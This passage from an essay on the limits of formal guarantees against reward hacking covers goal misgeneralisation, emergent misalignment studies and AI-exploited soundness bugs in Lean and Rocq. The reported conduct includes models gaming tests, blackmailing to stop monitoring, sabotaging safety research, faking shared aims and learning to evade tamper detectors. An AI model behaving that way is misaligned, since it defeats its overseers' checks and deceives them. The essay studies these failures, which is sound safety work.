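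Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. In four comparable systems without proofs, one year of bug reports contained 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users to find bugs. But protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, and the three research prototypes would probably have had protocol bugs without the proofs.

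The bug closest to the verified code was a crash in a function the tools generated from it. The function builds a list of the requests a server has missed, and it ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

In both cases the proofs seem to have removed bugs where they applied, leaving the remaining bugs at the boundary. This is useful to reviewers because the boundary can be small. In the three distributed systems, the specification, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that a proof alone can't establish anything about a deployed system, but they also quote a summary of its value, that it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". A reviewer of lean-zip would do well to start with the archive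 parser and the runtime.

### Three claims about a trained network

A reviewer of a trained network has no such short list. A compiler translates a verified program into machine code step by step, and the result is supposed to do exactly what the program specifies. Training doesn't translate a reward function into a network in this way. To get from a theorem about rewards to a statement about a network in use, one needs three separate claims:

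1. The reward is safe to optimise.
2. Training in fact optimises it.
3. The network behaves outside training as it did in training.

The results of Skalse and colleagues concern the first claim, which can hold even if the second is false. No policy could hack the repaired boat reward, but it gives 11 points to a boat that always races and 10 to one that circles forever. A training run that stops at 90 percent of the maximum score can therefore produce a boat that never races. If racing scored 100 points instead, the reward would still rank all policies the same way, but circling would earn only a tenth of the maximum, and the same training run would have to produce a boat that usually races. The two versions are equivalent under Theorem 1, although the 100-point version is much safer to train on.

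Real training runs can miss their targets, as happened with the worst-case method of Liu and colleagues. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate also depends on training reaching an equilibrium.

The third claim can fail even if training finds a perfect optimum. States that training never reaches add nothing to a policy's value. Two networks that act alike in training and differently everywhere else therefore have the same value under every reward function, so no choice of reward can make training select one over the other. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the details of the learning algorithm, and none of these appears in the theorems about rewards.

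### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

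They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in a new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. If it had run into walls, that would have been a failure of capability. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new situation, one that treats it as pursuing some reward and one that treats it as a mechanism with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the first explanation fits better but the agent's reward is still low.

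The designers wanted the CoinRun agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so the proxy reward and the true reward were the same. A reward always forms an unhackable pair with itself, on any set of policies. The CoinRun rewards therefore meet the strictest definition in Skalse and colleagues' paper, but the agent still does the wrong thing.

It is hard to predict which of several goals that match the training reward a network will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. In CoinRun, the part of the agent's network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward learned different stand-ins for the coin.

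When the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Making an agent more capable, however, may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using models of the world and of its reward. A better model of the world makes the agent less clumsy in new situations, but if its model of the reward is biased, it will also pursue the wrong goal more competently.

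### A guarantee that covers new situations

It is possible to prove something about the third claim. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that faces many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts. In most training levels, the intended goal and some unintended one require the same behaviour. In a small share α, they require different behaviour, and such levels are common after training.

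Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner collects at least 99 percent of the possible reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in 99 percent of later mazes, the mouse may collect only 1 percent. The first theorem generalises this example. If training stops anywhere within ε of the highest average reward, and α is no larger than ε, then training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly, though the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

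The remedy is to train for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average reward. An imaginary opponent chooses the mix of levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent tries to make that shortfall small. The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward after training, whatever mix of the levels it then meets. The proof is short:

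1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. Its worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε against every mix the opponent could choose.
3. The mix of levels after training is one of those.

The mouse that always runs to the corner fails this standard completely, because the opponent can choose only mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

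In experiments with three small maze games, ordinary training reliably taught the agent the right goal only when the two goals required different behavior in enough of the levels, about 10 percent in two of the games and 1 percent in the third. The best regret-based method worked even when the goals differed in this way in only one level in 100,000. But it was given the highest possible score for each maze, which a separate program calculated by solving the maze. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the games. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because training had not reached the policies the theorem describes.

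The second theorem's guarantee about new situations therefore depends on stronger versions of the other two claims. Training has to come close to a worst-case optimum, which is harder than achieving a good average. The reward also has to be right in the rare levels the opponent seeks out, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption openly. The guarantee also covers only levels the opponent could have chosen.

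### Does a network pursue its reward?

CoinRun bears on a wider dispute about what reward does. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people misunderstand its role. Training uses the reward only to adjust the network's weights, and nothing in this procedure requires the network to represent the reward, let alone to want it. A trained network has the tendencies that training happened to strengthen. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point by comparing networks with people. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

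Selection still ties behaviour to reward. Training would have weakened any tendency that regularly reduced reward, so whatever the network pursues must at least go together with reward on the training tasks. This is why theorems about high-scoring policies are informative at all. But even a perfect match in training, like the one between reward and the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, doesn't show that the match will hold on other tasks.

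A second reply is that some agents do represent reward, such as a planner that scores possible futures with a learned model of its reward. Turner's argument is weaker for these agents, though the learned model can be wrong in new situations.

The most important reply for present systems is that seeking a high score works on every training task. It might be simpler for a network trained on thousands of different tasks to work out what each grader rewards than to learn thousands of separate habits. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked are some evidence for this. But the attack gained them no points, so their behaviour also looks like a habit that persisted after it stopped being useful.

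Turner is right that training a network on R doesn't logically imply that it will pursue R. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does. Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentives of agents that maximise a reward, so their analyses apply to a trained network only if there is separate evidence that it is such an agent.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

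The most striking evidence that reward hacking can change a network's behaviour elsewhere comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to reward hacking. They made sure that the model knew about some possible hacks, either from its instructions or from synthetic documents in earlier training.

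The model learned to hack and began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

The study also tested several remedies. The most reliable, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but it mostly did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

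Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100 percent of the time. They then measured misbehaviour in other settings. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. If the training instructions included a sentence such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models hacked just as before but scored about the same as models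 that had never learned to hack.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, also reproduced the Anthropic study with open models and found low rates of misbehaviour in most of their tests. Inoculation prompting did not measurably benefit their models, but the researchers agree that the low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

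### Why a proof about the reward would not have predicted this

The program that computes the reward gave the same reward for a given hack whether or not the instructions allowed it, so the conclusion of a proof about the reward, the environment and the set of available policies would have been the same for both training runs. The pair of rewards is hackable in both runs or in neither, and the best policy under the proxy is to hack in both. Yet only one run produced a model that was prepared to blackmail people.

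One could object that the true reward differs between the two runs. Designers who have given permission to hack may not mind it, and a true reward can take account of their instructions because these are part of the state. By that standard, the first model is hacking its reward and the second is not. This is a reasonable description of the two runs, but it does not predict the blackmail. Neither run contained an occasion for blackmail, so the states where it was possible had a visit count of 0 and contributed nothing to the value of any policy under either reward.

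Guarantees that hold for policies close to a base policy have the same limitation if developers measure the distance only on the training tasks. A network uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes it cheat on programming problems can also change how it answers an email. A divergence measured on programming problems will not reflect the change in how it answers email.

The most likely explanation involves what the network had learned before the training began, which all these theorems leave out. Jose and Stastny suggest that the text on which language models train links cheating with untrustworthy characters, so strengthening one strengthens the other unless the instructions make cheating compatible with being a good assistant. Even if this is wrong in detail, two training runs with the same reward can end differently because of their starting points. Khalifa, Khan and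 Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that when just 1 percent of the examples in an earlier round of training showed reward hacking, the hacking returned during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

### Attempts to prepare a model in advance

Even if a sentence in the instructions can prevent the damage, building the same idea into the model beforehand may not. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws in training tasks. The model seemed convinced, speaking well of reward hacking and defending this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, higher than models that had not been trained on the documents.

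Another set of documents did have an effect. It described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and models trained on it reasoned that way about ethical questions after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. They tested one model and one kind of task, with far less text than a large developer could use. Still, their result is a reason not to treat what a model says it believes as a forecast of what training will do to it.

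Teaching a model good principles first also doesn't seem to be enough. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with rules such as never to game an evaluation and never to help anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. On programming problems that nobody can solve honestly, the original model's rate of hacking rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a constitution learned to hack too. Mixing in rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking.

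In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests and the models with a constitution to 60 percent, but by the end the difference had almost disappeared. The constitution mainly affected how the models explained themselves. In 92 percent of cases where they answered harmfully, they first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the original model. On simple written tasks unlike the programming problems, however, the models that had learned the constitution still hacked less than the original model after the same training.

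### Good behaviour under test

Theorems about the reward don't establish any of this, so developers have to test the finished network, and a version of the third claim applies to those tests too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the usual test questions, but much less well on questions that resembled the bad examples.

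In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programs with undisclosed security holes. Even when insecure programs made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the instructions asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers to 25 percent of the same questions, which had nothing to do with programming.

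After inoculation prompting, instructions that looked like the one used in training triggered the misbehaviour, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. These experiments trained models to imitate examples and did not use reinforcement learning. When the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning, the hidden misbehaviour became rarer but did not vanish. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that ordinary safety training after the hacking left their model misaligned in some contexts. An earlier Anthropic study of inoculation prompting also found that its effect sometimes weakened with longer training. The technique is probably still worth using, because it reduces misbehaviour even on the questions that trigger it, but good behaviour on standard questions is poor evidence that it has worked.

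A cryptographic proof that a model passed its test does not close this gap. Some protocols let a company prove that its model reaches a certain accuracy on an auditor's data without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company can get a valid certificate of more than 99 percent accuracy for a model that is right less than 30 percent of the time on fresh data from the same source.

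## Errors in proofs and in proof checkers

In most of the failures described so far, the proof was correct but did not cover what went wrong. However, some published proofs are mistaken, and expert readers can miss the mistake for years.

### OAEP

In 2001, James Manger attacked OAEP, a padding scheme for RSA encryption, using a server's error messages, which the security proof did not cover. The same year, Victor Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* that the proof itself had a gap.

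Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed OAEP in 1994 for any function f that anyone can compute but only the receiver can reverse. RSA is one such function. The sender adds a row of zeros to the message m, picks a random number r, and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r) and t = r ⊕ H(s).

The ciphertext is f(s, t). The receiver reverses f, works out r and then m, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

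Cryptographers believed that the proof covered attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. They reasoned that nobody can produce a ciphertext with the zeros in place without computing G(r), and that anyone who has done so already knows the message, so having it decrypted would reveal nothing new.

Shoup noticed that this fails for an attacker who already holds somebody else's ciphertext. The sender of that ciphertext has computed G(r), so the attacker can reuse r without knowing it. Suppose that f leaves s readable and hides only t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. Such a function can still be hard to reverse, because nobody can find t. The attacker proceeds as follows:

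1. Read s, and flip some bits in the part that carries the message. Call the result s′.
2. Flip the bits of the hidden t in which H(s) and H(s′) differ. The receiver will now compute the same r as before.
3. Ask for the decryption of the new ciphertext. Because r is unchanged, G(r) is too, and the zeros are still in place. The receiver returns the original message with the chosen bits flipped, and the attacker flips them back.

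Nobody has built a function with exactly these properties from standard assumptions. But Shoup proved that the usual kind of reduction, which runs the attacker as a black box, cannot prove OAEP secure by assuming only that f is hard to reverse.

OAEP is still safe with RSA. Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 2001 that OAEP is secure if it is hard to recover even s from f(s, t). With RSA, a program that recovers s can be used to recover t as well. Running it on the ciphertext, and again on the ciphertext multiplied by a known random factor, gives enough information to solve for t. Because the program has to succeed twice, the guarantee is looser. An attack that works once in a million attempts yields a method of reversing RSA that works only about once in a trillion. Users had relied for seven years on a proof that did not exist, but nobody had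 to change any software.

### OCB2

OCB2 is a method for encrypting long messages with a block cipher such as AES while also protecting them against forgery. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who gets one suitable message encrypted can always forge another.

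OCB2 divides a message into blocks and gives each position a secret mask. It adds the mask before and after applying the cipher, except for the last block, where it adds the mask only before. The proof relies on a lemma that allows both methods as long as no mask is used with both.

A sender never breaks this rule, because each message gets a new set of masks, but the receiver has to process whatever arrives. Suppose the sender encrypts a two-block message, in which the first block is an ordinary one. If an attacker submits a forged one-block message with the same masks, its only block is the last one, so the receiver treats that block's mask the other way. The attacker can then compare the two results to work out a valid authentication code for the forgery.

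Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had separately extended the attack to reading encrypted messages. The four researchers published their results together in 2019, and ISO dropped OCB2 from its standard. The proof had stood for 14 years. The lemma was correct, but the proof's mistake was to apply it without checking its condition for the receiver as well as the sender. A small change to OCB2, treating the last block like the others, would have made the proof work.

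### A missing hypothesis in Theorem 2

A similar but milder error occurred in the theory of reward hacking. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that, for a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. As published in 2022, the theorem required only that the set include two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* pointed out in May 2026 that this condition is not enough.

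Take a set that contains only two policies, A and B, and suppose that the true reward prefers A. There are three kinds of proxy:

| The proxy prefers | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|
| A | Equivalent, because it ranks the set in the same order |
| B | Hackable |
| Neither | Unhackable, but trivial |

The theorem promises a proxy that fits none of these rows, and no such proxy exists.

Longer lists of policies can fail too. The visit counts of the boat at the fork all lie on a single line, so a designer who listed a thousand of its policies would still find only the three kinds of proxy in the table.

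The corrected theorem therefore excludes such *collinear* visit counts. The original proof needs this condition because it uses a path from the true reward to its opposite that has to avoid trivial rewards. A reward is trivial if it assigns zero value to the difference between any two policies' visit counts. When all these differences point along one line, this requirement is a single equation, and its solutions form a wall between the true reward and its opposite that every path has to cross. If the visit counts of three policies form a triangle, a trivial reward has to satisfy two independent equations. The solutions are then more like a pole in the middle of a room, and a path can go around them.

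*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission "a minor oversight", which seems fair. The published proof used the condition without stating it, but the condition fails only in special cases that are easy to exclude, and the rest of the proof stands. The cleaning robot's eight plans satisfy the condition, as will almost any list of three or more behaviours in an environment with several choices to make. A list of two behaviours never satisfies it, so if a designer allows an agent only to carry out a task or hand it to a person, the theorem offers no freedom, and any useful proxy has to rank those two options correctly.

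Theorem 1, the main negative result, is not affected. The same paper proves a more general theorem that includes Theorem 1 as a special case, which is a further reason to trust it. The new proof is not completely independent of Theorem 1's original proof, because it borrows a lemma about how policies correspond to visit counts.

### What a proof checker promises

The original Theorem 2 is false for two policies, so anyone trying to prove it in a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), would have got stuck. In a proof assistant, the author writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The front end expands each proof into elementary steps, and a smaller program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed rules. No step can rest on a condition that the author never states. Gilles Barthe and colleagues checked the repaired OAEP proof this way in 2011,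 using Coq, and the theorem about doubly-efficient debate also has a machine-checked version.

A checker is *sound* if it accepts a proof only when the formal statement follows from the axioms in use. That statement may still differ from the one the author had in mind.

For example, suppose somebody formalises the boat race and declares the discount factor to be a natural number below 1. The only such number is 0, so nothing after the first step counts. A boat that races with probability p then has a proxy value of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and a true value of p. Both rise with p, so the original reward, which made the boat circle for ever, is provably unhackable. The proof contains no error, and a checker should accept it. Only a person who reads the definitions will see that the theorem covers only the first step.

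A formal statement can also be deliberately misleading. In *A better Lean checker*, Jason Rute (2025) gave a two-line example in which Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0" because the first line redefines the plus sign as multiplication. The example does not exploit a bug in the kernel, since one times zero is zero. But at the time, none of Lean's standard checking tools flagged it, and Lean's display commands showed the statement as "1 + 0 = 0".

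Lean's developers have since built Comparator, a tool that compares the statement proved in an untrusted file with one that the user supplies separately. It processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, and according to Lean's documentation it can run a second checker, nanoda, alongside the official kernel. Comparator would expose the redefined plus sign, but it would not catch the faulty discount factor in the boat example if the user's own statement contained it.

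### Proof checkers as a source of reward

Developers who train language models to prove theorems usually base the reward on a proof checker's verdict, giving 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. If the checker is sound and the statements are right, this reward is about as good as a proxy can be. A model cannot change the verdict through flattery or a long argument, as models in the debate experiments did with their judges.

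If a single soundness bug lets a proof checker's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, the kernel can be made to accept a proof of anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A faulty human or AI judge might wrongly accept a fifth of all bad answers, whereas a kernel with this bug will accept every bad answer that includes the exploit. If a model can honestly prove 60 percent of its training problems, the exploit raises its score to 100 percent, including any problems whose statements are false.

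Training also gives a model many chances to find such a bug. If one attempt in a million triggers it, a run that checks ten million proofs will reward about ten such attempts, and each reward makes the model more likely to trigger the bug again.

In 2025 something close to this happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Users of Lean's discussion forum discovered that the model had exploited a bug in Lean. One of its solutions was supposed to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. At the crucial point, the solution has Lean search for a suitable step. The search does not fill the gap, so Lean should have rejected the solution.

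The bug was in the front end, not the kernel. Rute explained in the forum discussion that DeepSeek had relied too much on the front end, and that the separate tool for rechecking with the kernel was not designed to detect a missing theorem. If Lean drops a theorem, the kernel can correctly report no errors in what remains.

The gap could not have been filled in any case, because the intermediate claim was misstated. It was meant to compare the average of m numbers with the m-th root of their product, written as the product to the power 1/m. Another forum user, Thomas Zhu, noticed that Lean treats 1/m as division of whole numbers, which rounds down. For two numbers, 1/m becomes 0, and anything to the power 0 is 1. The claim therefore becomes that the average of any two non-negative numbers is at least 1, which is false when both are 0.

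It is unclear whether the model was deliberately cheating. Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning, and that it may have treated the search command as a legitimate step. The reward would have reinforced the step either way.

### Traps and second opinions

Rute thought that better tools would make such cases rare. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, doubted this and argued that developers should expect bugs in checkers and design training accordingly. Training rewards a model for breaking the checker, and nobody is notified when it succeeds.

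One proposal was to mix known falsehoods into the training problems as "canaries", or to include both a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, or proofs of both a statement and its negation, it must be faulty. The test takes little effort, but a checker that passes may still be faulty. As Rute noted, a model may not attempt an obviously false statement, even if it would use the same exploit on a plausible one. GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard every model caught this way might end up with one that avoids the traps. This worry is reasonable, because the agents that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it.

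The other proposal was to have a second language model read each proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified the search command in the DeepSeek solution as a gap, though o3 also reported several errors that did not exist. Both also rejected another DeepSeek solution that Lean had accepted, a proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they had trouble following its long chains of commands. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but the reviewer is still a trained model acting as a judge, with the weaknesses that Kenton and colleagues found in theirs. If its verdict affects the reward, training will push the prover towards proofs that the reviewer accepts, whether or not they are correct.

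Authors sometimes knowingly write proofs that rely on more than the kernel. Lean has a command that settles a question by running compiled code and adding the answer as an axiom, so anyone who accepts the proof must also trust the compiler. GasStationManager found this command in 11 published solutions by another model, Kimina-Prover. The one solution examined closely used it harmlessly, to count the elements of a small set.

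*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, later showed how that trust can fail. It describes a text-handling function for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers in an extreme case. From this contradiction, one can "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. (A genuine formal proof, which Anthropic announced, takes 13 million lines.) The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the result would have seen an extra one.

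### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable. In 2026, people found a series of bugs in the kernels themselves, many with the help of AI.

The most conspicuous case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof". It contained no visible gaps, and the official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

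*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the bug to the simplified internal copy that the kernel generates when it processes certain complicated data definitions. A part that the definition never used could be missing from this copy and go unchecked, and the disproof's contradiction was in such a part. An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the front end checks that part. The disproof used a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

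Nanoda did check the part in question but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

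On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 acknowledges that the bug could also get a false proof past Comparator, the tool recommended for proofs from untrusted sources.

### More bugs in Lean and Rocq

The bug behind the Collatz disproof was one of eight soundness bugs described in Lean's release notes between 22 July and 21 August 2026. The 22 July note describes an earlier one, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10 August notes list five bugs, including these two. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without a second checker. Three more followed in the 21 August patch release, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models.

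Nanoda caught some of the false proofs that the official kernel accepted:

| Fault behind the false proof | Nanoda's verdict |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data definition (Collatz) | Accepted by a week-old version, rejected by the current one |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected |
| A faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Accepted |
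| A memory counter that overflowed on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | Not affected |

The third row is the most troubling because both checkers had the same bug, although different people had written them in different languages. The Collatz disproof had to combine two different bugs to pass both checkers. Multiplying two checkers' failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently, therefore underestimates the chance that both fail. A third checker, lean4lean, shares the Collatz bug because its developers copied that part from the official kernel, but they believe it does not have the faulty test. So for each row, at least one current checker would probably have rejected the false proof, though not always the same one.

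The fourth row concerns the runtime, which also contained one of the two bugs found around lean-zip. An overflow in the runtime corrupted the running kernel's memory, and an attacker could use this to produce a false proof even if all the kernel's logical rules were correct. The developers also stopped supporting old versions of a library for large numbers, because its errors could lead Lean to accept a false statement.

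According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, the three bugs reported by Selsam all require deliberately constructed input. They pose little risk to mathematicians who write their own proofs in the normal way. The risk is greater for a developer who rewards a model for whatever the kernel accepts, because the model can write anything the training set-up allows and is rewarded even for input that exploits a bug. The same release therefore added checks on definitions that the kernel had trusted because it had generated them itself.

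Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. In 2026 people working with Claude found seven in Rocq. A Rocq bug that Vasilev (2026) recorded that August shows how small such a fault can be. An author can switch off one of the consistency checks inside a module, and Rocq is supposed to switch it back on when the module ends. But one of two internal copies of the setting stayed off, so Rocq reported that the check was active while the kernel accepted inconsistent definitions. Rocq's developers have long kept a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0, when the system was called Coq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle, a third major system, has also had soundness bugs.

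The number of discoveries reflects how hard people and AI models were searching more than any decline in the software. The bugs already existed, and each repair leaves one fewer to exploit, though nobody knows how many remain. They cast little doubt on theorems that people have proved in Lean for their own purposes, because a bug of this sort affects only proofs built around it.

### A $256 wager

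After the Collatz episode, two people who work with formal proofs made a bet about what would happen next. One is a researcher in formal methods and computer security. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that

- passes Comparator,
- is examined and discussed by at least two experienced Lean programmers on the community's forum, and
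- turns out to be flawed, but only after at least 48 hours.

The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser will pay $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

Both expect further soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them, but they disagree about whether experts will notice quickly. The researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. The researcher adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs because somebody asked them to look, or came across some while hacking a reward. Security work also shows that clever attacks can be hard to anticipate. Programmers hold contests to write code that hides its real function, and the Rowhammer attack changes data in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells,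 which no proof about the software would have covered.

The Lean programmer replies that an exploit has to survive many kinds of inspection. Users can examine every stage between the text of a proof and the steps that reach the kernel, and a trick that gets past one stage usually looks odd at another. For example, Lean's front end rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof if someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. The commands needed to interfere with Lean's workings are distinctive and easy to search for. Investigators can also export the finished proof as plain data and study it on a clean system, where none of the author's code can run. The programmer is less sure about exploits in enormous proofs, since an AI system can produce 100 million lines, and admits to having thought less about faulty statements.

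So far the evidence favours the programmer. People who examined the Collatz disproof soon found the trick, as did Claude. But Kumar published the disproof openly, and nobody had tried to make the trick hard to find. A system trained to get past both the kernel and an AI reviewer would have had practice in hiding its exploits.

Even if the programmer wins the bet, proof checkers could still be unsafe as a source of reward. The bet covers a proof important enough for two experts to study, and it allows two days to find the flaw. During training, the checker may evaluate millions of proofs that nobody will read, and the model's weights change within minutes of each result. A false proof that earns reward can do harm even if nobody believes it, since models that learned to cheat on programming tests in Anthropic's experiments later misbehaved in other ways.

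## How to state and check a guarantee

After these failures, cryptographers kept writing security proofs but changed what a proof has to state and what happens before anyone relies on it. Some of these changes would also help with guarantees against reward hacking, but others depend on advantages that AI developers don't have.

### What cryptographers changed

The Goldwasser–Micali proof guarantees that every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as keys grow, it eventually falls faster than 1 divided by any power of the key length. An advantage of 2^(−k/1000) for a k-bit key meets this definition, but with a 2,048-bit key it is 0.24, so the attacker would guess the encrypted bit correctly 74 percent of the time.

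From the 1990s on, Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others published bounds that engineers can fill in with their own numbers. For example, if somebody encrypts q blocks of data under one key in counter mode, with a cipher that works on n-bit blocks, then

advantage ≤ advantage against the cipher itself + q²/2ⁿ⁺¹.

With the 64-bit blocks of older ciphers, the last term reaches one half, the largest advantage possible, after 34 gigabytes. With AES, which has 128-bit blocks, it is about 2⁻⁶⁷ after the same amount of data. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that such limits matter in practice by recovering a login cookie protected by a 64-bit cipher, in a mode with a similar limit, after collecting about 785 gigabytes of traffic. The standard for TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's security protocol, now gives limits on how much data one key can safely protect. For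 AES-GCM the limit is about 24 million full-size records.

Cryptographers also widened their models of the attacker after each new kind of attack, as they did with running times and with SSH's buffers and counters. This work has no natural end, because a defence against one attacker can help another. In an example from Koblitz and Menezes, a program hides its running time with dummy steps. It carries out a multiplication for every digit of the key and discards the result when the digit is 0. An attacker who can disturb the chip during that multiplication then learns the digit, because the final answer is still correct only if the program discarded the result.

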